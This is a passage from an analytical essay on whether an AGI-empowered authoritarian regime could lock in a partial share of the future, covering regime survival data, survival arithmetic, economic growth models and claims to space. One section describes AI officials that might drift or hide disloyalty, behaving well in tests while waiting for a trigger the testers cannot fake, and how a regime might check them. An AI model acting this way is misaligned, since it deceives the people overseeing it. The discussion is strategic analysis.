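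### Actual and expected shares

An expected share is the average of the shares a regime might end up with, weighted by their probabilities. A regime with a 20% chance of controlling everything and an 80% chance of controlling nothing has an expected share of 20%, and so does a regime that is certain to hold a fifth of the world forever. But the first creates a one-in-five chance of global lock-in, while the second has already achieved partial lock-in.

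People often don't say which kind of share they mean. In the 80,000 Hours profile, Clare writes that a totalitarian actor who gained control of one of today's most powerful countries could control "a significant fraction of humanity's future (in expectation)". That could be true because the actor would probably keep the country, because it would have some chance of gaining much more, or both.

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) give a good argument for thinking in expectations. They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. If an existential catastrophe must be permanent, nobody can say whether this is one until humanity has either escaped or run out of chances. They argue that potential "isn't binary" and define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss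 of a large fraction of expected value. Under this definition, the takeover would count at once. If the hope of escape later disappeared, that would be a second catastrophe, because humanity would lose most of the expected value it had left.

Greaves makes this definition more precise. In the simplest of her versions, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V | C) > α × [E(V) − E(V | X)]

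E(V) is the expected value of the future as things stand, and E(V | C) is its expected value given that C happens. X is humanity's immediate and painless extinction, and α is a large fraction, such as 50% or 90%. The left side is the expected loss from C, and the term in brackets is the expected loss from extinction.

The formula gives the same result for a coup that secures a fifth of the future for certain and one that brings a 20% chance of controlling all of it. If value is proportional to resources and whatever a regime controls is worth no more than extinction, either coup would reduce expected value by 20%, so neither would be an existential catastrophe if α is 50%. An assessment of lock-in has to distinguish them, because only the first settles what will happen.

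An expected share also depends on what the person estimating it knows. In Greaves's "Secret lock-in" case, a dictatorship takes over the world and powerful AI makes its rule permanent, but only the inner circle knows about the lock-in. Everyone else reasonably hopes to overthrow the regime. If the secret came out, outsiders would raise their estimate of the regime's share of the future to nearly 100%, even though its hold had not changed. A rise in a regime's expected share may therefore mean only that people have learned something about it. Greaves would prefer to say that the catastrophe was the takeover, not the discovery, so she favours a version of the formula based on what an event would cause rather than what it would reveal.

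### Influence beyond a regime's borders

A regime can shape parts of the future that it does not own. For example, Clare writes in the 80,000 Hours profile that a totalitarian power could influence how humanity governs space. If the regime with 5% of the star systems also had a veto over the rules for settling the rest, it could delay other countries' launches for centuries or refuse to let its exiles settle anywhere. Hadshar, also writing for 80,000 Hours, suggests that the first power to develop advanced space capabilities might be able to make such decisions alone, although she says it is unclear whether being first would confer that advantage.

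Counting the veto as control of every star system would be an exaggeration, because the regime could not decide how people lived in the other 95%, but the veto might still be its greatest effect on the future. Stead and Hobbs's test for power, whether an actor can overcome resistance, helps to separate control from influence. A government that can impose a rule on unwilling countries controls that decision, while one that only lobbies for the rule has influence over it. The clearest approach is to state the regime's share of territory or resources and separately list any shared decisions it can settle.

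A regime can also extend its influence through threats. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals, and Bob, who cares about them a great deal. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. A regime with few resources could exploit humane neighbours in the same way by threatening to mistreat its own people.

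A regime's influence over a shared decision may outlast the regime. A dictatorship could help write the rules for dividing up star systems and collapse ten years later. Forethought's essay argues that if star systems are easy to defend, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. The dictatorship would then have permanently altered the distribution of power. This would be lock-in, but it would be authoritarian lock-in only if some of the lasting owners were authoritarian regimes.

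### Stating a claim of partial lock-in

"Autocracies could control a substantial part of the future" might mean almost anything. A claim that others can assess specifies:

- Who: one regime, a bloc that acts as one, or several separate regimes whose shares are added together.
- Share of what: people now alive, future people or minds, output, usable resources or value, and within what boundary.
- How much: a minimum share, or the chance of exceeding each of several thresholds, with any power over shared decisions listed separately.
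- How long: a number of years, or until nothing foreseeable would end the regime's control.
- How sure: the probability that the regime will actually hold this share, the date of the estimate and the evidence behind it.

This illustrative claim covers all five: "On the evidence available in 2026, there is a 4% chance that a single authoritarian government will come to hold at least 10% of the Milky Way's settled star systems and keep them for a million years."

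## How a regime could last without ruling the world

To keep its share of the world for a million years, a regime would have to escape everything that has ended past regimes. No government has lasted even 1% of that time. AGI might remove domestic threats, but a regime that controlled only part of the world would still have foreign rivals.

### Why regimes have fallen

*AGI and Lock-in* discusses four causes of past instability: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, internal rebellion, and technological or social change.

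Foreign intervention includes conquest, as when Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded the Aztec empire when it was about a century old. Outsiders can also change a country without conquering it. Japan had almost completely given up guns during its isolation, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. According to Caplan, Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

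A leader's death can bring someone with different ideas to power. Egorov and Sonin (2024) explain in *Authoritarian Institutions* why dictators rarely prepare well for this. A successor may have great power over the former ruler's fate, so choosing one is dangerous, but having no successor also destabilises the regime. The ageing leaders of Egypt, Libya, Zimbabwe and several other countries went for years without giving a designated successor any power, and their succession plans failed. Ruling parties that regularly replaced their leaders did better, as in Mexico from 1930 to 1994 and China from 1976 to 2019.

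Some rebellions succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside, while others defeat forces that stay loyal. New technology can also spread ideas that undermine the existing order, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread.

Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, recorded how more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies, ended. Coups by soldiers or other insiders were the most common cause. Changes that the rulers themselves directed, such as turning a monarchy into a republic, were also very common. Wars between states ended more regimes than popular uprisings did, and the natural death of a leader was the least common cause.

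Leaders' deaths may matter more than this count suggests, because a successor can take years to transform a regime. The Soviet Union collapsed a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in both the Soviet Union and communist China.

Autocracies have also often ended through elections in recent years. Frantz and Wright report in *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* that of the 44 authoritarian regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017, 19 lost power through elections and 10 through protests. A ruler determined to stay forever could avoid electoral defeat by never holding an election that the opposition might win.

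### How long autocracies last

*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. It defines a regime by the formal and informal rules that determine which group supplies the leaders and who influences policy. By this definition, Iran had two regimes between 1925 and 2010, the Pahlavi monarchy and the Islamic Republic, and each outlasted its first leader.

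The median regime lasted 14 years. Military regimes and personalist ones, in which a single dictator has most of the power, lasted a median of eight years. About 13% of military regimes fell each year, compared with about 2% of monarchies. About half of all dictatorships survived the fall of their dictator.

Authoritarian regimes often give way to other authoritarian regimes, as happened in more than half of the breakdowns that Geddes and colleagues recorded. The median period of unbroken autocratic rule was 23 or 28 years, depending on the dataset, so a country can remain under dictators much longer than any one regime lasts. A long series of short dictatorships could be terrible for the people living under it, but it would not show that any ruler had found a way to stay in power.

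The typical dictatorship lasted around ten years between 1946 and 2000, but has lasted nearly 25 years since then, according to an analysis by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright reported by Democracy Digest. The increase coincides with the spread of digital surveillance and censorship, though this does not prove that technology caused it.

Curing ageing might not keep dictators in power much longer. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a statistical model of how long dictators rule in a podcast by Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. Authoritarian leaders stay in power for about 12 years on average, and he estimated that they would stay only about four years longer if they did not age. New dictators have many enemies and a high risk of losing power. The risk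 falls as they get rid of competitors, then slowly rises again, partly because of age. Relatively few die at home in bed, and most are overthrown by powerful people around them.

Caplan had estimated an 80% chance that an ageless Stalin would still be ruling Russia. He and Sandberg disagree, but an average over all dictators is weak evidence about one who had already killed most of his potential rivals. Sandberg's model also removes only aging, so its dictators still depend on human generals, ministers and guards, whom AGI could replace.

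### How AGI could remove the internal causes

A regime that wanted to last would first need a durable record of what it was trying to preserve. A written text is a poor record, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, what they would have thought about dilemmas that new technologies create. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a regime could instead store its values in a mind, such as a detailed computer emulation of the ruler's brain or an AI system that had questioned the founders at length about difficult cases. Later officials could ask this mind what to do.

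MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But *AGI and Lock-in* argues that the copies might fight one another, each pursuing its own happiness, because humans partly want things for themselves. AI systems designed from scratch to serve the regime would be a safer choice.

The regime would also have to protect the record from damage. The simplest method is to keep several copies and trust the majority. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, the chance that most copies are wrong is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and about 1 in 100,000 with five. More efficient codes achieve the same reliability with less storage. The regime could protect calculations in a similar way, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer.

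These methods fail if a single event damages all the copies. An earthquake could destroy every copy in a data centre, so the regime would need to keep copies in many places.

A regime with AI officials and soldiers would no longer depend on people who might turn against it. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had almost 100,000 regular employees in 1989 and between 500,000 and two million informants, in a population of about 16 million, according to CNAS's *The Digital Dictators* (2020). The regime collapsed anyway. Egorov and Sonin observe that dictators tend to surround themselves with loyal but incompetent subordinates, who leave them badly informed. A ruler whose AI staff were both loyal and competent would not face this trade-off. Plotters would have no officers to recruit, and an unarmed population could hardly defeat an army of machines.

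The population might not even want to rebel. MacAskill thinks that people may one day be able to choose the preferences of their children and of AI systems. A ruler who controlled those choices could create citizens who sincerely supported the regime, and would then have little need for surveillance or terror.

The hardest internal problem is keeping the AI systems loyal. They would have to learn as they worked, and learning might change their goals. Error correction would not prevent this, because it would preserve the changed goals as accurately as the old ones. The regime could keep an untouched copy of the original system and restart it whenever an important question arose, telling it only the facts it needed. MacAskill compares this to bringing back the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

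Even the original system's answer might depend on how someone presented the facts. The regime could therefore give many copies the evidence in different orders and check whether they agreed. For everyday work, it could often reset its AI systems to a well-tested state. For tasks that required long experience, such as scientific research, copies that had spent much less time on the subject could approve or reject each new design.

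A disloyal system might still behave well in every test and wait for a signal that the testers could not fake. For example, it might rebel only when shown the factors of a number too large for the testers to factor. To guard against this, the regime could supervise its systems more closely whenever something unprecedented happened, or inspect their internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. They also cannot rule out every way its goals might change. But they think it more likely than not that a determined institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to.

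A regime would be vulnerable while it was automating. Until AI systems could supervise and repair one another, people would need access to them, and an engineer or minister with enough access might seize power without the support of any soldiers. Automation would remove the risk of a traditional military coup but could make this kind of takeover easier.

### What a partial regime would lack

All these measures protect a regime from its own officials and subjects. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes a dominant institution with no military or economic equal to show that a regime could also withstand everyone else. A partial regime does not have that advantage, and several other steps of the argument are weaker without it.

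A dominant institution could use AI that was slow and expensive but thoroughly tested, because it could forbid everyone else from using anything better. A regime with rivals would have to keep up with them. If a rival built faster or more capable systems, the regime might have to deploy its own before it knew whether they were loyal.

A globally dominant institution could also stop technological progress, or forbid philosophical enquiry that might change its AI systems' values. A regime that ruled only part of the world would fall behind other countries if it stopped developing technology and they did not. If its AI systems stayed loyal only as long as they were never exposed to certain arguments, it would also have to keep out ideas that people could discuss freely abroad.

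A partial regime's backups would also be less secure. A dominant institution could spread copies of everything it needed across the planet, but a partial regime would have to keep most of its copies on its own territory, where an enemy might destroy them all in one war.

A rival might also become overwhelmingly strong. MacAskill expects that if AI greatly accelerates its own development, one country or alliance will become far more powerful than all the others, because even a small lead could quickly grow. An authoritarian regime elsewhere would then survive only if the dominant power chose not to remove it, or if conquest remained too difficult even for that power.

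### What could keep rivals out

Defence dominance would let a weak regime survive beside strong ones, because holding territory would be much easier and require far fewer resources than taking it. *AGI and Lock-in* applies this reasoning to alien civilisations. If nobody could threaten occupied territory, any locked-in part of space could stay locked in even after contact with aliens. The same defensive advantage would protect a regime from human rivals.

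Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill argues that a defensive advantage could be permanent if it lasted into technological maturity, when people have invented every major technology, because no new weapon could then upset the balance. But a regime would have to survive every advance before that point, and nobody knows whether the final balance would favour defence. Defence might have the advantage between distant star systems but not between neighbouring countries on Earth.

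Deterrence can protect a regime even when attack is easy. A government with nuclear weapons may be unable to stop an invasion, but it can deter one by threatening to retaliate. North Korea's rulers, for example, can threaten much stronger enemies even though their country is poor.

Deterrence has to work every time, however, and decades of peace are weak evidence that it will. Sandberg told Wiblin and Harris that 70 years without nuclear war might mean the world is safe, or that it has been very lucky. If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years would still be about 45%. A new technology might also let an enemy destroy the regime's weapons before the regime could use them.

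AI-enforced treaties could reduce the danger further. Rivals often have reason to fear that the other side might break an agreement once it became stronger. Military AI systems that upheld the treaty whatever happened could remove that fear. A treaty that guaranteed borders would be enough to protect a partial regime from the countries that signed it.

Such a treaty might appeal to democracies as well as dictators, because it could spare both sides a ruinous war. It would also end one of the main threats to the dictatorship. Verification would be difficult, since each government would have to open its military AI to inspection and convince the other that it had no secret forces. The treaty would not protect the regime from a country that had not signed, unless the signatories also promised to defend one another.

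Autocracies might provide that mutual defence by cooperating. Althaus guessed that autocratic regimes control perhaps 20–25% of the world's economic output. He wrote that, by naive extrapolation, a coalition of them would get the same share of humanity's future if they did not reform. Egorov and Sonin report that authoritarian countries' share of world output has been rising, largely because of China. A coalition that depended heavily on China could lose much of its strength if China collapsed, reformed or turned against the other members.

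Outsiders may also decide that removing a regime is not worth a war, because even if they won, they might not replace it with anything better. Geddes and colleagues found that fewer than one in five regimes brought down by force (invasion, coup or uprising) gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three in four of those that lost an election or changed their own rules. Part of the difference may be due to the kinds of regimes that fall by force, but foreign governments still have reason to hesitate.

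Clare expects most other countries to resist a rising totalitarian superpower, and his estimate that an attempt at permanent rule has only a 5% chance of success depends partly on that resistance. NATO countries spent almost $1.2 trillion on their militaries in 2023, and he suggests that a large fraction of this spending might count as part of the effort. But he doubts that the institutions spending the money are paying attention to the routes that could lead to the worst outcomes.

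Althaus replied by pointing to alliances between autocracies. Althaus added that resistance would depend on how easy it was to attack a regime, and on how people weighed the suffering of its subjects against national sovereignty, non-interference and what they themselves stood to lose. If the regime were hard to attack and outsiders were reluctant to try, it could last.

Althaus's argument is stronger for a regime that stays within its borders. 80,000 Hours lists Nazi Germany, fascist Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge as totalitarian regimes that fell to military defeat, but all four had attacked other countries, so their enemies had reasons to fight beyond rescuing oppressed people. When a dictatorship threatens only its own subjects, each foreign government may also prefer that some other country fight the war.

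But the examples do not show that alliances between dictators last. The regimes of the three wartime allies that Althaus cited had all fallen by the end of 1945. Cooperation and foreign indifference could plausibly protect a regime for decades, but to protect it for a million years, they would have to persist through enormous changes in who its neighbours were and what those neighbours wanted.

### The arithmetic of survival

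Suppose that a regime has the same small chance, h, of collapsing every year. Its chance of surviving for T years is then

S(T) = e^(−hT)

If a regime has a constant yearly risk h of ending, it has even odds of lasting (ln 2)/h years, or about 0.69/h. To have even odds of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk of about 7 in 10 million.

The first two rates in the table would produce the median lifetime that Geddes and colleagues found and the more recent figure in Democracy Digest. The other rates are illustrations.

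| Yearly chance of collapse | Even odds of lasting | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 0.7% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 2.8% | 25 years | 6% | Less than 1 in a trillion | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | About 700 years | 90% | 37% | Practically zero |
| 7 in 10 million | About 1 million years | 99.99% | 99.9% | 50% |

V-Dem's 2026 report counts 92 autocracies, according to Fortune (2026). If each had a constant 2.8% risk of ending each year, about six would survive another century and almost certainly none would survive a millennium. That risk gives a regime roughly even odds of lasting 25 years. To have even odds of lasting a million years, a regime would need a yearly risk about 40,000 times lower.

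The formula also shows why control at home is not enough. If internal and foreign dangers are independent, their yearly rates add. Suppose a regime's 2.8% risk consists of 2.3% from internal causes and 0.5% from foreign ones. If AGI removed every internal danger, the regime would have even odds of lasting about 140 years instead of 25. Its chance of lasting a thousand years would still be under 1%.

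In practice, a regime's risk of collapse varies from year to year. Djuve and colleagues found that between 1% and 5% of regimes broke down each year from 1880 until the First World War, but about 20% did so in 1848, when revolution spread across Europe. The rate was nearly as high in the years immediately after each world war. A regime that seems safe in ordinary times may therefore face most of its danger in rare crises. Even if its only risk were one crisis a century with a 10% chance of collapse, that would average about 0.1% a year, and surviving for a million years would be practically impossible.

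Nobody knows the yearly risk that a regime with AGI would fall, and this uncertainty makes very long survival more likely than the average risk would imply. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% a year and a 10% chance that it is effectively zero. The average is 0.09% a year, and a regime that faced exactly that risk would have almost no chance of lasting a million years. But the actual chance is about 10%, because the regime survives if its risk is effectively zero. The chance of partial lock-in therefore depends mostly on whether any regime could reduce its risk almost to nothing. Data on past dictatorships cannot show whether that is possible, since none of them had AGI.

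### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime could reach such a low risk gradually. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make their position secure for another 20 years, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders could pass the point of no return before anyone had invented the technology to keep them in power forever, if they stayed in power long enough to obtain it.

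Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk falls. If the chance of failure is p₁ in the first period, p₂ in the second and so on, the chance of surviving every period is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

As long as failure is not certain in any period, this product stays above zero only if the chances of failure add up to a finite number. These examples all start with a 10% chance of failure.

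| Chance of failure in successive periods | Survives 10 periods | 100 periods | 1 million periods | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero | Zero |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% (10% divided by the period's number) | 74% | 59% | 24% | Zero |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% (halving each time) | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

When the risk halves each period, nearly all the danger comes early, so a regime that survives the first few periods will probably survive all the rest. In the middle row the risk also keeps falling, but too slowly for the regime to last forever. It still has a good chance of lasting an extremely long time.

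The length of each period also matters. If the periods double in length, as in MacAskill's example, 17 of them cover more than a million years. Even if the chance of failure stayed at 10% in every period, the regime would have about a 17% chance of surviving them all. It would eventually fall, but it could first rule for longer than our species has existed.

MacAskill's example has no foreign rivals, because its leaders control a world government. A partial regime could use ten secure years to improve its surveillance and its AI, but its rivals would have the same ten years to improve their weapons. Suppose its internal risk starts at 10% and halves each period, while foreign enemies add a constant 1% each period. Its chance of surviving would be about 30% over 100 periods and about 1 in 28,000 over 1,000. To reach escape velocity, the regime would need the foreign risk to keep falling too,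 perhaps because a treaty became steadily harder to break or because defence remained dominant until no new weapons were left to invent.

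## Whether a partial share would grow, shrink or stay fixed

A regime that nobody could overthrow might still become unimportant. If its neighbours' economies grew a thousandfold while its own doubled, it would keep all its territory and subjects but produce almost none of the world's output. It might instead grow until no rival could resist it, and partial lock-in would become global.

### Equal growth and accelerating growth

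Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, with output doubling about every 30 years. An economy that starts with output Y0 and grows at a constant rate g has, after t years, an output of

Y(t) = Y0 × e^(gt)

If every country's economy grows at the same rate, each country's share of the world economy stays fixed. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson gives the example of an American economy eight times the size of Britain's, which would still be eight times as large in a century, however rich both countries became.

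An authoritarian bloc with 22% of world output would keep that share only while its economy grew at almost the same rate as the rest of the world's. Growing one percentage point a year more slowly would reduce its share to about 9% in a century, while growing one point faster would raise it to about 43%.

Davidson argues that AGI could make growth accelerate. A country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more of them. In his model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Its output is

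Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

where k sets the pace. In the table, the world's starting output is 1. If a single united world economy would have begun by growing at 10% a year, then k is 0.1 and kt reaches 1.5 after 15 years.

| Starting shares | kt | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 69% and 31% |
| 60% and 40% | 1.5 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 86% and 14% |
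| 60% and 40% | 1.65 | 60 | 1.2 | 98% and 2% |
| 78% and 22% | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.28 | 93% and 7% |
| 78% and 22% | 1.2 | 12 | 0.30 | 98% and 2% |

If the authoritarian bloc is the one with the 22% share, its economy is 36% larger in the last row than at the start. Its share has fallen sharply because the other bloc's economy has grown more than fifteenfold.

That result assumes that the other 78% acts as one economy. If it instead splits into four equal blocs that don't trade with one another, the authoritarian bloc is the largest of the five and has 78% of world output by the time kt reaches 4.5. A bloc with the same starting share can therefore become irrelevant or dominant, depending on how well everyone else cooperates.

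The equation can hold only for a while, because it eventually predicts infinite output. For a bloc that starts with 60%, this happens when kt is about 1.67. Davidson calculates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with the vast majority of it, and he thinks doubling times of weeks may eventually be possible. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth that much. If they are right, shares will shift slowly, as they do now.

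### What could hold the leader back

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the others, because trading partners grow as a single larger economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it cut off trade, the countries that produce the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc can outgrow everyone else only if it starts with more than half of world output.

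No country produces half of world output today, but he thinks AI could take the leader past that point. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar increase would give the United States about 70%. The American share is 25%, so it cannot rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's did, the share would be about 73%. China could also pass half if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial expansion. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

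A leading country would still depend on foreign suppliers. No country could make advanced chips alone without a severe loss of output, since it would have to rediscover, for instance, everything known to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Davidson doesn't think this would stop a determined leading country. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, a country with more than half of world output would keep that share. If its economy then doubled every year, its output would recover in about 19 months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw in order to negotiate better terms. But a monopoly supplier could bargain too, by threatening to wait a few months and work with the runner-up instead.

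Davidson takes technological diffusion much more seriously. Followers can copy technology that a leader has to discover, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Foreign customers can train their own AI on the output of a model they rent, and can take apart any robot or chip they buy.

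Selling the technology abroad would also be very profitable. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services to, for example, German manufacturers. The first advanced robots might then come from German factories, and those robots would build the next generation there too. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban some of its own companies' most profitable sales.

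Davidson suggests two ways this might happen. A small group might seize power, replace officials with obedient AI and impose the restrictions. Or the United States and its allies might extend their existing controls on chip exports until authoritarian countries fell too far behind to catch up. He considers the second more likely, and it is the one that would shrink an authoritarian bloc's share.

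Critics expect much less diffusion. If AI made research in the leading country a hundred times faster, foreign engineers working at human speed would still take months to reverse-engineer a new product, and it would be obsolete before they could make their own. A six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. Spying would also become harder, because few humans would know the important secrets. Others reply that followers would have their own AI, which could speed up copying as much as inventing. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether other countries would have comparable AI in time.

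How much being behind reduces a country's share also depends on how fast everyone is growing. Suppose two equal countries follow the same path, one six months behind the other. If output doubles every 30 years, the follower has 49.7% of their combined output. It has 41% if output doubles every year, and only 1.5% if output doubles every month. But the follower catches up six months after the leader reaches the limits of growth. The gap becomes permanent only if the leader uses those six months to take something the follower can't get back.

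A bloc might also hesitate to leave others behind for fear of setting a precedent. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal wealth, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer that nobody start. He doubts that this fear would be decisive, because a government can stop part of its own country from breaking away, and countries with a shared ideology might trust one another not to repeat the process. A coalition of autocracies with little in common except their enemies would have less reason to trust one another.

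He tentatively thinks the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to block diffusion, and he doesn't know whether it would.

A single company could conceivably do the same, though Davidson thinks it unlikely. It would need a monopoly on the best AI and then more than half of the world's productive physical capital, which he puts at about $400 trillion. If it began with $1 trillion and had nine months before competitors caught up, its factories and robots would have to double every month. At the one doubling a year he originally estimated, this would take almost nine years. He later decided that the company might have better AI than he had assumed, which makes success more plausible. If it succeeded, its executives could rule without having started from a large country or bloc.

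His analysis leaves out military force. Nuclear deterrence already protects North Korea from the United States, whose economy is about 1,000 times as large. Extreme growth might eventually produce a way to disable nuclear weapons, or move so much industry into space that the threat of retaliation no longer deterred an attack. Until then, an authoritarian regime's share of world output could fall to 2% while it still ruled a fifth of the world's people.

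The model also doesn't show whether the winner would stay democratic. *How to make the future better* warns that even democratic countries could well become autocratic once they no longer need human labour for their economies or armies. An American-led bloc might outgrow today's autocracies until it produced nearly all the world's output, and then become an autocracy itself.

### The first division of space

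Resources in space are the clearest example of something a follower might never get back. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a regime with only 2% of the Sun's output would have more than 20 million times the energy that Earth receives. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists races to grab such resources among the challenges that could arise if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a few years.

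Suppose better technology gives one country 90% of world output. Once it has invented nearly everything it can, its growth slows and other countries catch up. But if it has already claimed 90% of the solar system, the others can learn everything it knows and still lack the energy and materials to match it. Davidson points out that claims on space could make a temporary lead permanent in this way even if each country claimed only a share proportional to its output.

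He leaves open whether the leader would take more than its proportional share. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, particularly if its rivals realised that they would be powerless once it had everything. But it might persuade them not to resist by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty. Forethought's newsletter lists other possible advantages of going first: scarce orbital slots, more chances to improve designs, experience with space robots, and material that doesn't need launching from Earth.

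*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the EA Forum, goes further, arguing that the first power to start a Dyson swarm, a huge collection of satellites that gather a star's energy, would have a high chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage if AGI has not already settled the matter. One reader replied that economic growth on Earth might produce such an advantage before anyone needed to go to space. Another thought that the difficulty of sending energy and data between planets made permanent dominance by one country less likely. None of these arguments includes a worked estimate of how much a leader would gain by going first.

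It is also unclear who would lead in space. The Center for Global Security Research (2025), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported from a workshop that the United States had weakened badly in space relative to China and was poised to lose its long dominance. In March 2026, according to the Belfer Center's *New space race*, NASA announced a $20 billion programme for a permanent outpost on the Moon, aiming to return there before China arrives. But a lead in satellites or Moon landings could disappear quickly if AGI transformed manufacturing.

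Beyond the solar system, when a regime launches could matter more than how large its share is. MacAskill estimates that small spacecraft travelling at close to the speed of light could reach every star system in the Milky Way, using the energy the Sun emits in minutes or hours. If the launches took ten hours of the Sun's whole output, a regime with 2% of that output could complete them in about three weeks. A regime that launched a month before its rivals, at the same speed, would reach every system a month before them. If each system belonged to whoever arrived first, the regime could claim the whole galaxy from a 2% share, unless its rivals built faster craft and overtook it.

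In an auction, by contrast, whoever was richest on the day of the sale could buy the most. In the model that starts with shares of 60% and 40%, the smaller bloc could afford 40% of the star systems at the start, 14% when kt reached 1.5, and 2% soon afterwards. It would therefore want an early auction, while its rival would want to wait. The blocs could also agree on an allocation that ignored wealth, such as an equal portion for every person, but the leading bloc would have less reason to accept one as its advantage grew.

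Current law settles little about who can claim what in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from appropriating space by use, occupation or any other means. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* describes a dispute over whether the ban also covers private companies, and whether it covers minerals once extracted. If it covers neither, a regime could make its claims through companies it controlled.

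Any division would also need enforcement across huge distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* points out that someone who cheats a trading partner in a distant part of the galaxy might benefit for millions of years before the news reached everyone else. It discusses placing a superintelligent watcher aboard every probe sent to settle another star system. Such watchers could protect a small regime's territory as reliably as a large one's. But whoever controlled what the watchers enforced might control the whole galaxy, in which case the regimes with shares would be subordinate to a singleton.

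Some writers doubt that today's ownership claims would survive. *On owning galaxies* mocks the idea that shares in an AI company will one day buy galaxies, and attributes it to a lack of imagination about what AI will change. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects on moral grounds to a scenario in which wealth from before AGI becomes permanent ownership of galaxies, because it would lock some people into relative poverty forever. Both objections apply less to a regime with its own spacecraft and weapons than to a shareholder, because the regime would not need a court to recognise its claims.

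### Whether owners could keep what they had claimed

Initial shares determine long-term shares only if later conquest is rare. The fullest recent analysis, *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (Millidge, 2025), describes a hypothetical war between two technologically mature civilisations of similar size, one in the Milky Way and the other in Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away.

The attacker's three main weapons are lasers, projectiles and invasion ships. Lasers give no warning, but their operators have to aim using information that will be 5 million years out of date when the beam arrives. The beams could destroy planets and infrastructure around stars, because their orbits are predictable, but would usually miss small habitats that changed course at random. Projectiles travelling at 90% of the speed of light could steer towards such habitats, but the defender might have more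 than 250,000 years' warning and would only have to blind them or push them slightly off course. Invasion ships would have to slow down, which would make them visible for thousands of years, and they would be far from their own supplies when they faced an established civilisation.

Millidge concludes that an attacker would normally use up more resources than it could gain, so each galaxy would stay with whoever settled it first. He makes an exception for attackers who hate the defender enough to accept that loss. A fanatical regime could be such an attacker or provoke one.

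Defenders' advantage is much smaller between neighbouring star systems. Over the 4.2 light years to the nearest star, a laser's targeting information would be less than nine years old by the time it hit, and a projectile at 90% of light speed would give only about six months' warning. Millidge thinks defenders would still have a slight edge at this distance. Some military analysts argue that attackers have the advantage in space generally, because defenders lose the concealment, fortified positions and nearby supplies that help them on Earth.

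*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned critique, accepts that defence probably wins between galaxies but disputes much of the physics. For instance, it calculates that an intergalactic laser would need an aperture about ten orders of magnitude wider than Millidge assumed. It also objects that he builds the result into his analysis by assuming the sides are equal. That assumption matters a great deal for partial lock-in, because a regime with 2% of the galaxy's star systems might face an opponent with almost fifty times its resources, at the close range where defence has the smallest advantage. A regime with a whole galaxy to itself would be safer.

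### The case that the world will unify

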